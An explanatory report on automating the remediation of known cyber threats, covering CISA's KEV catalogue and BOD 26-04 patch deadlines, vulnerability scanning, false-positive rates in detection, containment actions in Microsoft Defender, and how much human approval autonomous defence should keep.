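# Autonomous Remediation of Known Cyber Threats in Military and Commercial Networks

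## Known cyber threats and the steps that remove them

Autonomous remediation is the use of software, increasingly AI software, to stop a cyberattack, remove its cause and restore service with little or no human review. Antivirus programs have quarantined malicious files on their own for decades, and most phones install their own updates. In most organisations, people still do the harder work of deciding whether an alert is real, disconnecting important machines from the network and changing software that a business or military unit depends on. Companies and armed forces now have to work out which of these tasks a machine can take over, and how soon, for threats that have already been identified and described.

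### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST also includes weak procedures, such as a help desk resetting passwords for any caller, which a software update cannot fix. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) uses "patch" more broadly, for any correction or addition to installed software, including new features. One reason people are reluctant to install patches is that a security fix can come with other changes they did not request.

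Publicly listed vulnerabilities carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that have been used in real attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three criteria for listing a flaw: a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code against it without the system owner's permission, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count, even against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code does not count. The remedy is normally the maker's update, but for a product that is no longer supported, it is removal from the network. One entry, CVE-2026-20253, covers a function in Splunk Enterprise (a program for searching computer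 logs) that failed to check who was calling it.

A known threat is any attack method, malicious program or vulnerability that someone has already identified and described, so defenders know what to look for. A zero-day flaw, by contrast, is one that attackers have found before a fix exists, often because the software's maker has not heard of it. Once someone reports a zero-day, it becomes a known flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that the danger usually rises at that point, because publication prompts more attackers to write exploits.

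It is hard to tell from the published figures how much of the trouble comes from each kind. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found that 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, the most common way in. That share includes zero-days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, put the mean time to exploit at about minus seven days, so attackers struck on average a week before the patch came out. However, a few flaws that attackers used quietly for months could by themselves pull that mean below zero. A defender that handles only known threats will miss the opening days of many attacks.

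There is better evidence that attackers keep returning to familiar methods. Verizon found mostly well-documented techniques in malware that attackers had built with AI help. In the median case, 55 existing malicious programs did the same job, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. The data end in November 2025, and AI models have improved a good deal since.

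### One incident from start to finish

A hypothetical parcel company runs a public web server where customers track deliveries. The server's software has a vulnerability listed in the KEV catalogue. The maker released a patch nine days ago, and the company plans to install it on Sunday, during its monthly outage. On Thursday night, an attacker's script scanning internet addresses for this software version reaches the server and sends it a malformed request. The server runs a command hidden in the request, and the command downloads a backdoor, a small program that lets the attacker return at will.

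Endpoint monitoring software, sold as "endpoint detection and response", detects this. It runs on each endpoint (a single computer, server or phone) and records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they open. Tonight the web server program has started a command shell, which is almost never legitimate. The software sends an alert to the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, either inside the company or at a hired firm.

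An analyst there opens the alert. She sees it only because other software has filtered out nearly everything else. NIST's guide *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations filter recorded events down to a number that people can read. She first has to rule out a false positive, which is harmless activity that a detector reports as an attack. An administrator doing late maintenance could produce the same alert. She finds no maintenance on the calendar, a vulnerable software version on the server and a strange request in its logs, so she declares an incident.

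The next step is containment, which means stopping the intrusion from spreading. The analyst wants to isolate the server, but that will stop parcel tracking for every customer, so she rings the manager responsible for the service. He agrees, and she presses a button that makes the endpoint software block every connection except its own link to the operations centre. She could instead have let the attacker continue inside a sandbox, a sealed environment, to watch. Nelson and colleagues warn that such a delay gives the attacker time to reach other systems, and they want the legal department to discuss the idea first.

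Incident responders copy the server's disk as evidence, find the backdoor, change the passwords stored on the machine and search the rest of the network for the same signs. Installing only the patch on Thursday night would have closed the vulnerability but left the attacker inside. For that reason, BOD 26-04, a directive CISA (2026) issued in June, requires US federal civilian agencies in certain cases to check whether an attacker got in before the patch was installed. The directive also sets deadlines for patching.

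System administrators now take over. They usually belong to a different department and are responsible for keeping services running. They rebuild the server from a clean backup, but the backup still contains the vulnerable software, so they have to patch it before reconnecting the server to the internet. They download the patch, confirm that it comes from the software's maker, test it on a spare machine, install it, restart the server and check that the new version is running. Then the analyst lifts the server's isolation. Parcel tracking returns on Friday afternoon, and the operations centre monitors the server closely for some days.

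This whole process, from containment to restored service, is called remediation. Software raised the alarm and carried out the isolation and the installation, but people made every decision in between. The invented company also recovered faster than many real ones do. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery from a real incident now often takes weeks or months, whereas a decade or so ago it usually took a day or two.

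### Why known flaws stay open

The parcel company had a working patch and a date for installing it, but many organisations have neither. A maker may announce a flaw days, weeks or months before the patch is ready. In the meantime, the owner can apply a manual workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature if the business can do without it. A patch may never come for old equipment that its maker no longer supports. CISA advises removing such equipment, which is sound advice for an office router but expensive to follow for the computer that runs a crane.

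Patches can also do damage. Souppaya and Scarfone describe patches that silently change security settings, creating a new vulnerability while fixing the old one, and others that disrupt operations until someone uninstalls them or restores the machine from backup. Testing catches some of these problems but takes staff and time, and the flaw stays open meanwhile. In heavily regulated sectors, the manufacturer may have to test and certify each update first, and a customer who installs an update without this certification can lose the warranty. Souppaya and Scarfone still recommend patching, because an organisation has far more control over disruption from a patch than over disruption from an attack. That is right as a general policy, but it is less help to an administrator who must decide quickly whether to patch a particular server and has no spare machine to test on.

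Some machines remain vulnerable because staff run out of time to patch them, nobody knows they exist, or someone restores an old backup that brings the flaw back. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV-listed flaws on their systems in 2025.

Even a quickly published description of a threat does not protect anyone by itself. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Russia launched the data-destroying program HermeticWiper against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published ways to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

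Finally, an intruder who enters through a known flaw can do something unfamiliar once inside. Kutscher describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that spies have planted on network devices such as routers, which generally cannot run endpoint monitoring software. The backdoor routinely survived restarts and standard clean-up, and patching the device would not have removed it. In some cases it went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

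### Levels of human control

A system that responds to attacks can operate under three degrees of human control. Under human approval, which military writers call having a human "in the loop", a person must agree before the system acts. Under human supervision, or with a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. A system acts without review when no person checks the action before or while it takes effect. Reading the logs afterward is good practice, but it does not count as supervision. An action also goes unreviewed when its supervisor has too many to watch, such as four hundred an hour.

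How much control people keep over a system does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. A playbook, which is a preset sequence of responses to a given kind of alert, can run without human review even though it involves no AI. An AI agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, may need approval before each one.

A single system can also hold different levels for different actions. The parcel company might set up its defences like this:

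| Action | Level of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file that matches a known malicious program | Acting without review | An analyst can restore the file later |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Human supervision | One person stops work, and reconnecting takes a minute |
| Isolate the public web server | Human approval | Every customer loses parcel tracking |
| Install a patch on a few test laptops | Human supervision | A bad patch affects few people |
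| Install the same patch on the web server | Human approval | A bad patch may mean restoring from backup |
| Erase and rebuild a computer | Human approval | Nobody can undo it |

Isolation appears at two different levels because the machines differ. Whether a company's defences are autonomous therefore depends on the action and the machine. Lohn and colleagues propose something similar, with autonomy depending on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. The analyst in the example had to phone a manager, and Lohn and colleagues note that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act either.

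In NIST's guidance, Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software take some containment actions automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. They suggest the same for removing the intruder's tools. Their advice on manual control is firmer, as they recommend that staff be able to choose and perform these actions by hand.

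An agent that must wait for approval at every step loses the speed that justified using it. Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and passing its access to another that steals data or demands a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for a manager to approve a response. Some decisions can still wait for a person, because the damage comes after the hand-over and can take time. Lohn and colleagues note that large transfers of data take time even for automated attackers, some of whom go slowly on purpose to avoid detection.

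### Military networks and the medium term

Armed forces use much of the same commercial software as companies and inherit its vulnerabilities, but they work under different rules and in worse conditions. CISA's directive covers only civilian agencies, and NIST's guidelines do not apply to US national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems agree. A ship or field unit may have only a slow, intermittent connection for receiving patches or asking experts for advice. A NATO research group that Lohn and colleagues quote expected defensive agents to work mostly alone because human cyber experts "will always be scarce on the battlefield". The case for acting without review is therefore strongest in military networks, but mistakes there can also do the most harm, since isolating the wrong server in the middle of an operation could be more damaging than the intrusion.

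Forecasts of when this might be allowed on defence networks often use the phrase "medium term", which has no agreed definition. Lohn and colleagues called autonomous cyber defence a long-term ambition, years away, and gave no date. They asked for assured research funding over at least five to ten years, which from 2023 runs to between 2028 and 2033. Here the medium term means roughly 2027 to 2032. A military could test and buy a new system in that time, but much of the equipment now in service will still be on the network.

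## Finding known flaws on a network and ranking them

Before anyone can patch a known flaw, they have to find out which of their machines have it. At the parcel company, one web server had it. A government department may have many thousands of machines, and vendors announce new flaws every day, so software has done most of this searching for years. Deciding which flaws to fix first, when there is no time to fix them all, is harder than finding them.

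### From a list of machines to a list of flaws

A vulnerability scanner first finds the machines on a network by probing every address and recording which ones respond. It adds any machines that management software or a cloud provider reports, then lists the programs on each machine. If it has a login, it can read the operating system's record of installed software, including exact version numbers. Otherwise, it has to infer the programs and versions from the machine's replies, since many servers include their software's name and version in them.

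The scanner then compares this list with the published CVE records, which name a product and the affected versions. For example, the developers of Gitea, a program for storing source code, fixed CVE-2026-60004 in version 1.27.1, so a scanner that finds an affected earlier version reports the flaw. CISA also publishes the KEV catalogue in a machine-readable format, and ComplianceHub.wiki (2026), a trade site, recommends downloading it daily and matching new entries against the inventory within hours. If a listed flaw gives attackers full control of an internet-facing machine, the software should open an emergency job and page the machine's owner without waiting for anyone's judgement, and none of these steps needs AI.

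A scanner cannot report flaws on a machine it does not scan. ComplianceHub.wiki gives the example of a scanner that covers all 4,000 machines in an inventory while the network has 5,200 live addresses. Coverage appears to be 100%, but 1,200 addresses go unchecked. Gitea servers are often missing from the inventory because a team sets one up for convenience and never tells the security department. Three years later, the server holds source code and passwords. Network appliances go unchecked when their owners assume the manufacturer takes care of them.

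Version numbers can lead a scanner to report a flaw that has been fixed or miss one that remains. Linux distributors often copy a security fix into the older version they support without adopting the newer version number, so a simple comparison raises a false alarm. A scanner can miss a flaw when an administrator installs an update but does not restart the program, because the disk holds the new version while the old code keeps running. False alarms also occur when a scanner compares builds from separate editions. For example, Citrix fixed a flaw in its NetScaler appliances in build 13.1-63.18 of one edition and build 13.1-37.272 of another. A scanner that treats the lower number as older will report a patched machine as vulnerable.

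Many programs also contain components that other people wrote. In August 2026, CISA added to its catalogue a 2021 flaw in Ajax.NET Professional, a library that developers build into web applications. A scanner that checks the server's operating system can miss the flaw because the library is inside an application and is not listed separately as installed software. A software bill of materials, a supplier's list of the components in a product, helps if the supplier provides one and keeps it up to date.

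### Four criteria and a deadline

Most organisations have ranked flaws by their CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. A typical rule allows 30 days for a "critical" flaw and 60 for a "high" one. The score does not show whether anyone is using the flaw or whether outsiders can reach the machine. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive that sets patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies, replaces that ranking with four yes-or-no criteria:

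- Publicly exposed: untrusted outsiders can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
- Listed: the flaw is in the KEV catalogue.
- Automatable: an attacker can reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit.
- Total control: the exploit gives the attacker full control of the vulnerable software, or all the information on the system. Anything less counts as partial.

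CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the directive's deadline for each of the sixteen combinations. They fit in a small grid:

| Machine and attack | Listed, total control | Listed, partial control | Unlisted, total control | Unlisted, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
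| Exposed, not automatable | 3 days and check | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 3 days and check | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

Any flaw that meets at least three criteria has a three-day deadline, and a listed flaw never has more than fourteen days. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. "Check" means a search for signs that an attacker is already inside, which the directive calls forensic triage.

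Press and vendor accounts of the three-day rule differ. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* describes the rule as applying when a flaw meets three of four criteria, which agrees with the grid. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells scanners, applies the three-day deadline and a check to every listed flaw that gives total control. This is too strict in one case, because such a flaw gets fourteen days if the machine is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack.

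CISA publishes its answers on listing, automation and control, but each agency must work out its own exposure, which can be difficult. runZero, which sells network-discovery software, asks whether a machine behind a firewall becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw that could make the firewall let everything through. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) adds that many agencies had blocked the addresses from which CISA scans them, and CISA has ordered them to stop. Agencies that do not report automatically must send CISA a list of reachable machines every seven days. A week-old list is of limited use for a three-day deadline, so an agency needs a more recent one for its own decisions.

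Data on the other criteria may also be missing. The directive says that answers will be available for every CVE, but *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) noted that ratings for automation and control had not traditionally covered all CVEs, and that few if any commercial scanners could use those ratings. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, handles such gaps sensibly by requiring a provider to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they cannot.

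The deadlines are in calendar days. Taking a server off the internet can lengthen its deadline, and a new KEV listing can shorten it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's suggested schedule for cases that need a check. Under it, an agency identifies these cases within two hours of the listing, then collects evidence, and only then patches, all within the first day. Software that automatically patches and restarts a machine the moment a flaw is listed could destroy evidence of a break-in, because restarting erases the data in the machine's memory.

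### Two flaws from August 2026

On 26 August 2026, CISA added six flaws to the catalogue in two groups with different deadlines. ComplianceHub.wiki describes both groups, and one flaw from each shows how the criteria work.

CVE-2026-8452 affects NetScaler, an appliance that many organisations put between the internet and their own servers. An attacker can run code on it from outside without logging in. The flaw is listed, the machine is exposed, attackers can automate the exploit, and the exploit gives them total control. Because all four conditions are met, the flaw must be fixed within three days and the machine must be checked. CISA set the deadline at 29 August.

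CVE-2015-3246 is an eleven-year-old flaw in libuser, a component of Red Hat Linux that manages user accounts. Someone who already has access to the machine can use it to become administrator. On an internal machine, the flaw is listed and gives total control, but the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated, so the grid gives fourteen days. That matches CISA's date of 9 September. On a public web server, the same flaw would meet a third criterion and get three days and a check. Exposure is judged by machine, so the server counts as exposed even if nobody can reach the flaw itself from the internet. The stricter result is reasonable because a public server is a likely entry point for an intruder. Ranking software therefore has to work out a deadline for each machine instead of copying the date in the catalogue.

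The NetScaler flaw also shows how much patching deadlines depend on the ratings. Citrix released the patch on 30 June and described the effect as instability, which sounds like partial control. If the grid had applied then, the patch for an exposed but unlisted flaw with partial control would have been due on 14 July if attackers could automate the attack and on 29 August if they could not. On 14 August the research firm watchTowr showed that the flaw let outsiders run code without logging in. An agency that changed its ratings that day would have had until 17 August to patch, without waiting for the KEV listing. Attacks began soon after watchTowr published its findings, and CISA listed the flaw twelve days after their publication.

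Some delay of this kind is built into the catalogue. In runZero's *From two weeks to three days*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, explains that staff had to check the evidence and the remedy, and also confirm that the exploitation mattered to federal interests. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein objects that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. The grid partly addresses the first objection, because an unlisted flaw can still get a three-day deadline, but only if its other ratings are right.

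For the many unlisted flaws, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will use a given CVE within 30 days. The directive's grid does not include EPSS, but an organisation could use it to order the work within a deadline group.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to the news site CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Since most of the flaws were never fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably covers only those that were, so the typical listed flaw would stay open for longer.

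Workload explains part of the decline. According to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of fixes over four yearly reports. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reports that the volume of KEV fixes rose from 73 million to 473 million, a 6.5-fold increase. Defenders made far more fixes than before but completed a smaller share of those needed. Qualys sells software for this work, so it benefits from its conclusion that people can no longer do it by hand, but the fall in Verizon's completion rate also suggests this.

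Measurements of how quickly attackers exploit flaws are less reliable than they appear. Mandiant's mean of minus seven days is measured from the patch's release. Qualys notes that Google's analysts had reported an average of minus one day for 2024. Such averages include only flaws that attackers have exploited, which Carpenter puts at about 1% of all CVEs. The security firm Checkmarx instead uses the median time from public disclosure. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, quotes its figures as 840 days in 2018 and under two days now. If Checkmarx groups flaws by the year of their disclosure, the recent figure is biased downward, because it leaves out recently disclosed flaws that attackers will first exploit years from now.

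The trend is probably real, but no single average is a good guide to how fast a defender must patch. A mean below zero combines two groups of flaws. Attackers used the first group before any patch existed, so fast patching comes too late to stop the first attacks. Fast patching helps with the second group, which includes flaws like NetScaler's, where owners had more than six weeks.

CISA argues that agencies can patch the worst flaws faster if they postpone the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA examined the flaws at one large agency. CISA official Chris Butera told reporters that 1% needed patching within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The review sorted the flaws but did not test whether the agency could install the patches in time. The percentages also don't show how many flaws need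 urgent patching, since 1% of a million open flaws would be 10,000.

Beardsley, now at runZero, said in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage a three-day deadline today. By runZero's count, CISA had set only 31 such deadlines by 10 June 2026, and Beardsley expected the number to climb steeply. CISA has continued to set short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that flaws in the web programming language PHP could let hackers take over government servers without a password. The full timetable binds agencies from 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they keep to it. Beardsley's doubt seems well founded, given a median of 43 days and how slow it is to install patches on live machines.

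### Chains of minor flaws

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said at a conference in September 2026 that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but that attackers with AI can now take flaws that look insignificant individually and "chain them together". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports his conclusion that the military must stop deferring patches and upgrades. CISA's method depends on deferring them, so a military network that adopted it would have to address his concern.

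Suppose the parcel company's public web server has an unlisted flaw that lets an attacker read one settings file. The flaw gives only partial control and the attack cannot be automated, so the deadline for fixing it is 60 days. The file contains a password for an ordinary account on the internal customer database, which has its own unlisted flaw that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's. Outsiders cannot reach the database directly and this attack cannot be automated either, so the second flaw can wait for the next upgrade. An attacker who combines the two flaws gets every customer's records, although neither flaw had a deadline shorter than 60 days.

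Fixing the web server breaks the chain if the exposed flaw is the only way in, and CISA could cite this as the reason its method puts exposed machines first. But an attacker who gets the password by tricking an employee doesn't need the web server flaw, and the database flaw is still open.

AI also makes the automation rating less reliable. Tenable examined CISA's ratings for more than 154,000 CVEs and found that 61% of the flaws attackers were using were rated not automatable. Many attacks get that rating because a skilled person has had to adapt them to each target, but AI agents increasingly do that work. If every flaw became automatable, the bottom row of the grid would be empty and no flaw could wait for the next upgrade. The 60% of flaws that CISA's sample agency could postpone would all be due within 60 days. The time CISA hopes to save therefore depends on a rating that AI is likely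 to change.

Defenders can use the same abilities. AI adds little to the basic matching, where a program that reads an exact version number is more dependable than a model that infers one. Looking up one of sixteen results doesn't require a model either. AI is more useful for work that involves reading and reasoning. A model can compare the code before and after a patch and judge whether a flaw described as "instability" is something worse. In NetScaler's case, the more serious problem became public only after six weeks. A model can also look for a bundled library inside an application and check whether the application ever calls the faulty function.

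Older software could also map routes through a network, but it relied on rules written for each kind of flaw. An AI agent can look for a route nobody has described and test it on a copy of the network. In the first half of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an attack chain in three of ten benchmark cases, Heaton reports. No earlier model had completed the chain, and models have improved since.

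A defender with such a map can first fix the flaw that the most routes pass through, even if it looks minor by itself. Errors and gaps in the inventory carry over to the map, so an agent that finds no route has not shown that none exists. A prudent policy would let the agent shorten the deadlines in CISA's grid but never lengthen them, because a deadline lengthened by mistake leaves a machine open to attack, while one shortened by mistake makes staff patch earlier than necessary.

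## Recognising an attack and containing it with preset rules

Even a good patching schedule leaves some flaws open for days or weeks, so defenders also have to catch attackers who use them. At the parcel company, software raised the alarm, but an analyst and a manager decided to isolate the server. Many companies now let software make that decision for some of their machines. The main danger is a false positive, which leads the software to cut off a machine or a person for no reason. False positives are far more common than people would expect from a detector's accuracy figures.

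### Five ways to detect an attack

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious file or message. Someone has to obtain and analyse a sample before writing one. The narrowest kind is a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. A hash match is almost never a mistake, but an attacker can change the hash by changing one byte of the file. Looser patterns catch more variants but also flag more harmless files. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this trade-off for detection rules in general.

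Software can recognise malicious network traffic by comparing each internet address or domain name that a machine contacts with a list of those that attackers have used. Defenders can share such a list easily and apply it within seconds. But it misses any attacker who has rented a new server. It also goes out of date, since an address that attackers used last year may now belong to an innocent customer of the same hosting company.

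A behaviour rule describes something attackers do, whatever file or address they use. One such rule raised the parcel company's alert when the web server program started a command shell. The rule works even if nobody has seen the backdoor before, but it needs a detailed record of what programs do, which many routers and other devices cannot supply. Some rules also match harmless activity. For example, attackers often use mshta.exe, a Windows program that runs scripts, but some companies' own software uses it too. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls an alert a "benign trigger" when the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate on that network.

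Statistical anomaly detection does not require a description of the attack. The software learns what is normal for each machine or person and reports departures from it, such as a web server that suddenly sends 40 gigabytes to an address it has never contacted. It must first observe the network for a period, and if an intruder is already there, it can learn the intruder's activity as normal. It can also miss an attacker who works slowly or uses a stolen account the way its owner usually does. New employees, new software and the Christmas rush trigger false alarms.

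Language models are usually used after one of these methods has raised an alert. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older monitoring, which applies fixed rules to fixed data, with agents that fetch more logs or look at related machines when an alert warrants it. At the parcel company, a model could have checked the maintenance calendar, the server's software version and the strange request, as the analyst did, if it had access to all three. A model that relies on alerts from other detectors cannot investigate an attack that none of them noticed.

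### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the parcel company's systems record a million events a day, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly reports only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it reports 9.9 hostile events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the share of its alerts that are real is:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

This is an application of Bayes' theorem. People who look at the 99% and forget how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. The security company CrowdStrike estimates that each alert takes five minutes to read. At that rate, reading them all would take 84 hours a day, or more than ten analysts working eight-hour shifts.

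Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, using an imaginary network that also produced a million records a day, 20 of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alerts would still be real. The false-positive rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to check each one.

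Defenders can improve the odds by requiring more than one signal before they act. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates but looks at network traffic, while the first looks at which programs start. The result depends heavily on whether the two make their mistakes independently:

| Detectors that must agree | Hostile events reported per day | Harmless events reported per day | Share of reports that are real |
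|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Two, where 10% of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three, with independent errors | 9.7 | 0.001 | 99.99% |

Each added detector leads to only about one extra missed event every ten days. But detectors are rarely fully independent. An administrator doing late maintenance may start an unusual program and also open an unusual connection, which sets off both detectors. Two detectors that read the same log are even less independent.

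The share of reports that are real also depends on how often a network is attacked. If the parcel company had one hostile event a day instead of ten, only half the reports from two independent detectors would be real. The same product's reports can therefore be less trustworthy on a network that is rarely attacked than on one that is attacked often.

### Containment actions

Once an alert seems real enough, the software or an analyst chooses from a fairly short list of actions:

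| Action | Speed | Side effects | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer from the network | Seconds if it is online | Its user or service loses nearly all connections | Release it from the security console |
| Tell other machines to refuse its traffic | Seconds on machines that are online | Shared services on that computer may stop | Lift the block |
| Disable an account | Seconds, though open sessions may last longer | The person loses email, files and other services | Re-enable it, with a new password if someone stole the old one |
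| Block an address, port or type of connection | Seconds | Legitimate traffic that matches the block also stops | Delete the block |
| Stop a process (a running program) | Almost immediate | Unsaved work and evidence in memory disappear | Restart the program, but the lost data is gone |
| Quarantine a file | Almost immediate | Software that needs the file may fail | Restore the file |

Microsoft's security product, Defender, offers the first two actions, which it calls "isolate" and "contain". *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an analysis by the security blog trackr.live, explains how they differ. Isolation happens on the suspect computer itself, so it still works when a laptop is in a café. Containment relies on the company's other machines to block the suspect device's traffic, so it works even if that device has no security software, but it doesn't help with a laptop in a café.

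Undoing these actions can be harder than the table suggests. According to trackr.live, an isolated laptop that normally sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted link to the office) may also lose contact with Defender. On Mac and Linux machines, users see no message and may report a network fault to a help desk that doesn't know about the isolation. A disabled account is easy to re-enable only if an administrator can still log in. In one test, a student got Defender to disable every account on a small network, including the administrator's.

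Other software can also undo a correct action. Microsoft's configuration guide warns about scripts that regularly check that every current employee has a working account. Such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled, giving the attacker access to it again.

Some actions suit one kind of attack and are nearly useless against another. *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, from the security company Red Canary, lists an action that allows only approved, signed programs to run. This stops an unknown backdoor, but it would probably not stop an attacker who uses mshta.exe, because Microsoft signs that program. Isolation would cut off the attacker in both cases, but it would disrupt the user more.

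### One playbook, step by step

A playbook can be very simple. In *Workflow Template*, from the workflow software vendor Torq, an analyst presses a button and the playbook isolates a computer, waits for confirmation and records the result in the case notes. An automatic playbook replaces the button with a trigger. Microsoft has published a step-by-step timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user had opened a malicious file, which used mshta.exe to fetch more code from the attacker's server.

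1. Detection, at 09:23:20. The fetched code ran, and two detection engines reported it within the same second. One flagged a suspicious command, and the other recognised a pattern typical of real attacks.
2. Decision, at 09:25:02. Defender combined the alerts and found one affected computer with no sign that the attacker had moved to others. It selected isolation, because malicious code was already running on the machine and disabling the user's account would not have stopped it.
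3. Start of the playbook, at 09:25:16. Defender issued the same isolation command that an analyst would have used. It logged the action and set a timer to release the computer automatically.
4. Isolation, at 09:25:28. The computer could now communicate only with Defender.
5. Handover to staff. An analyst received the isolated computer with a timeline of the attack and started looking for its cause.

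The sequence took 128 seconds, and Defender spent 102 of them reaching a decision. Isolating the computer took 12. Nobody at QNET had to intervene, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity afterwards.

However, the 128 seconds are counted from the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had code on the machine for most of an hour before Defender reacted. The two engines also responded to the same activity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent detectors.

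The release timer limits the damage from a false positive, but if the alert is real and no analyst looks at it in time, the playbook puts an infected computer back on the network. A company with nobody on duty at night would need a longer timer than one with a staffed operations centre. The playbook also has to cover a computer that is switched off when the command goes out. According to trackr.live, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, after which an administrator has to issue the command again.

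### Commercial products that act without approval

Defender's isolation command is part of automatic attack disruption, a feature Microsoft launched in 2023. Microsoft's documentation describes three stages. Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and finally contains them. Several kinds of machine-learning model, including small language models, help with this, but the possible responses are preset. According to the configuration guide, the feature needs no approval even if the customer has chosen Defender's "semi" automation level.

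Microsoft reports that its containment actions have a confidence level of 99% or higher on production data, which it defines as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real. This is much harder to achieve than a 1% false-positive rate. At the parcel company, with 9.9 real detections a day, it would allow one false alarm every ten days, or one per ten million events. Microsoft says it achieves this by combining signals and by running each new detector in audit mode, where it takes no action, before releasing it gradually.

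Microsoft measured this figure itself, and its own experts helped decide which incidents were real. Precision also excludes attacks that Defender missed or left for staff because the evidence was too weak. As explained above, an average over many customers may not hold for one quiet network. As trackr.live points out, Microsoft has not published false-positive rates for the wider deployment or overall figures for the time the feature saves.

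Microsoft is also cautious about which machines Defender isolates automatically. In May 2026 automatic isolation was in preview and applied only to employees' workstations. On critical servers such as domain controllers, which check logins for a whole Windows network, Defender blocks particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves essential functions running. The parcel company's web server is not a workstation, so Defender would not isolate it automatically. Defender could make the company's other machines block the server's traffic, which would protect them, but the intruder could still reach the server from the internet. Parcel tracking might still fail if it depended on a database on one of those machines.

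Microsoft's case reports show that containment can work without removing the attacker. In an early report, intruders tried to encrypt a company's files about half an hour after they became active. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so its protected machines were safe. Later that day the attackers tried again with other stolen accounts, and Defender had to contain those too.

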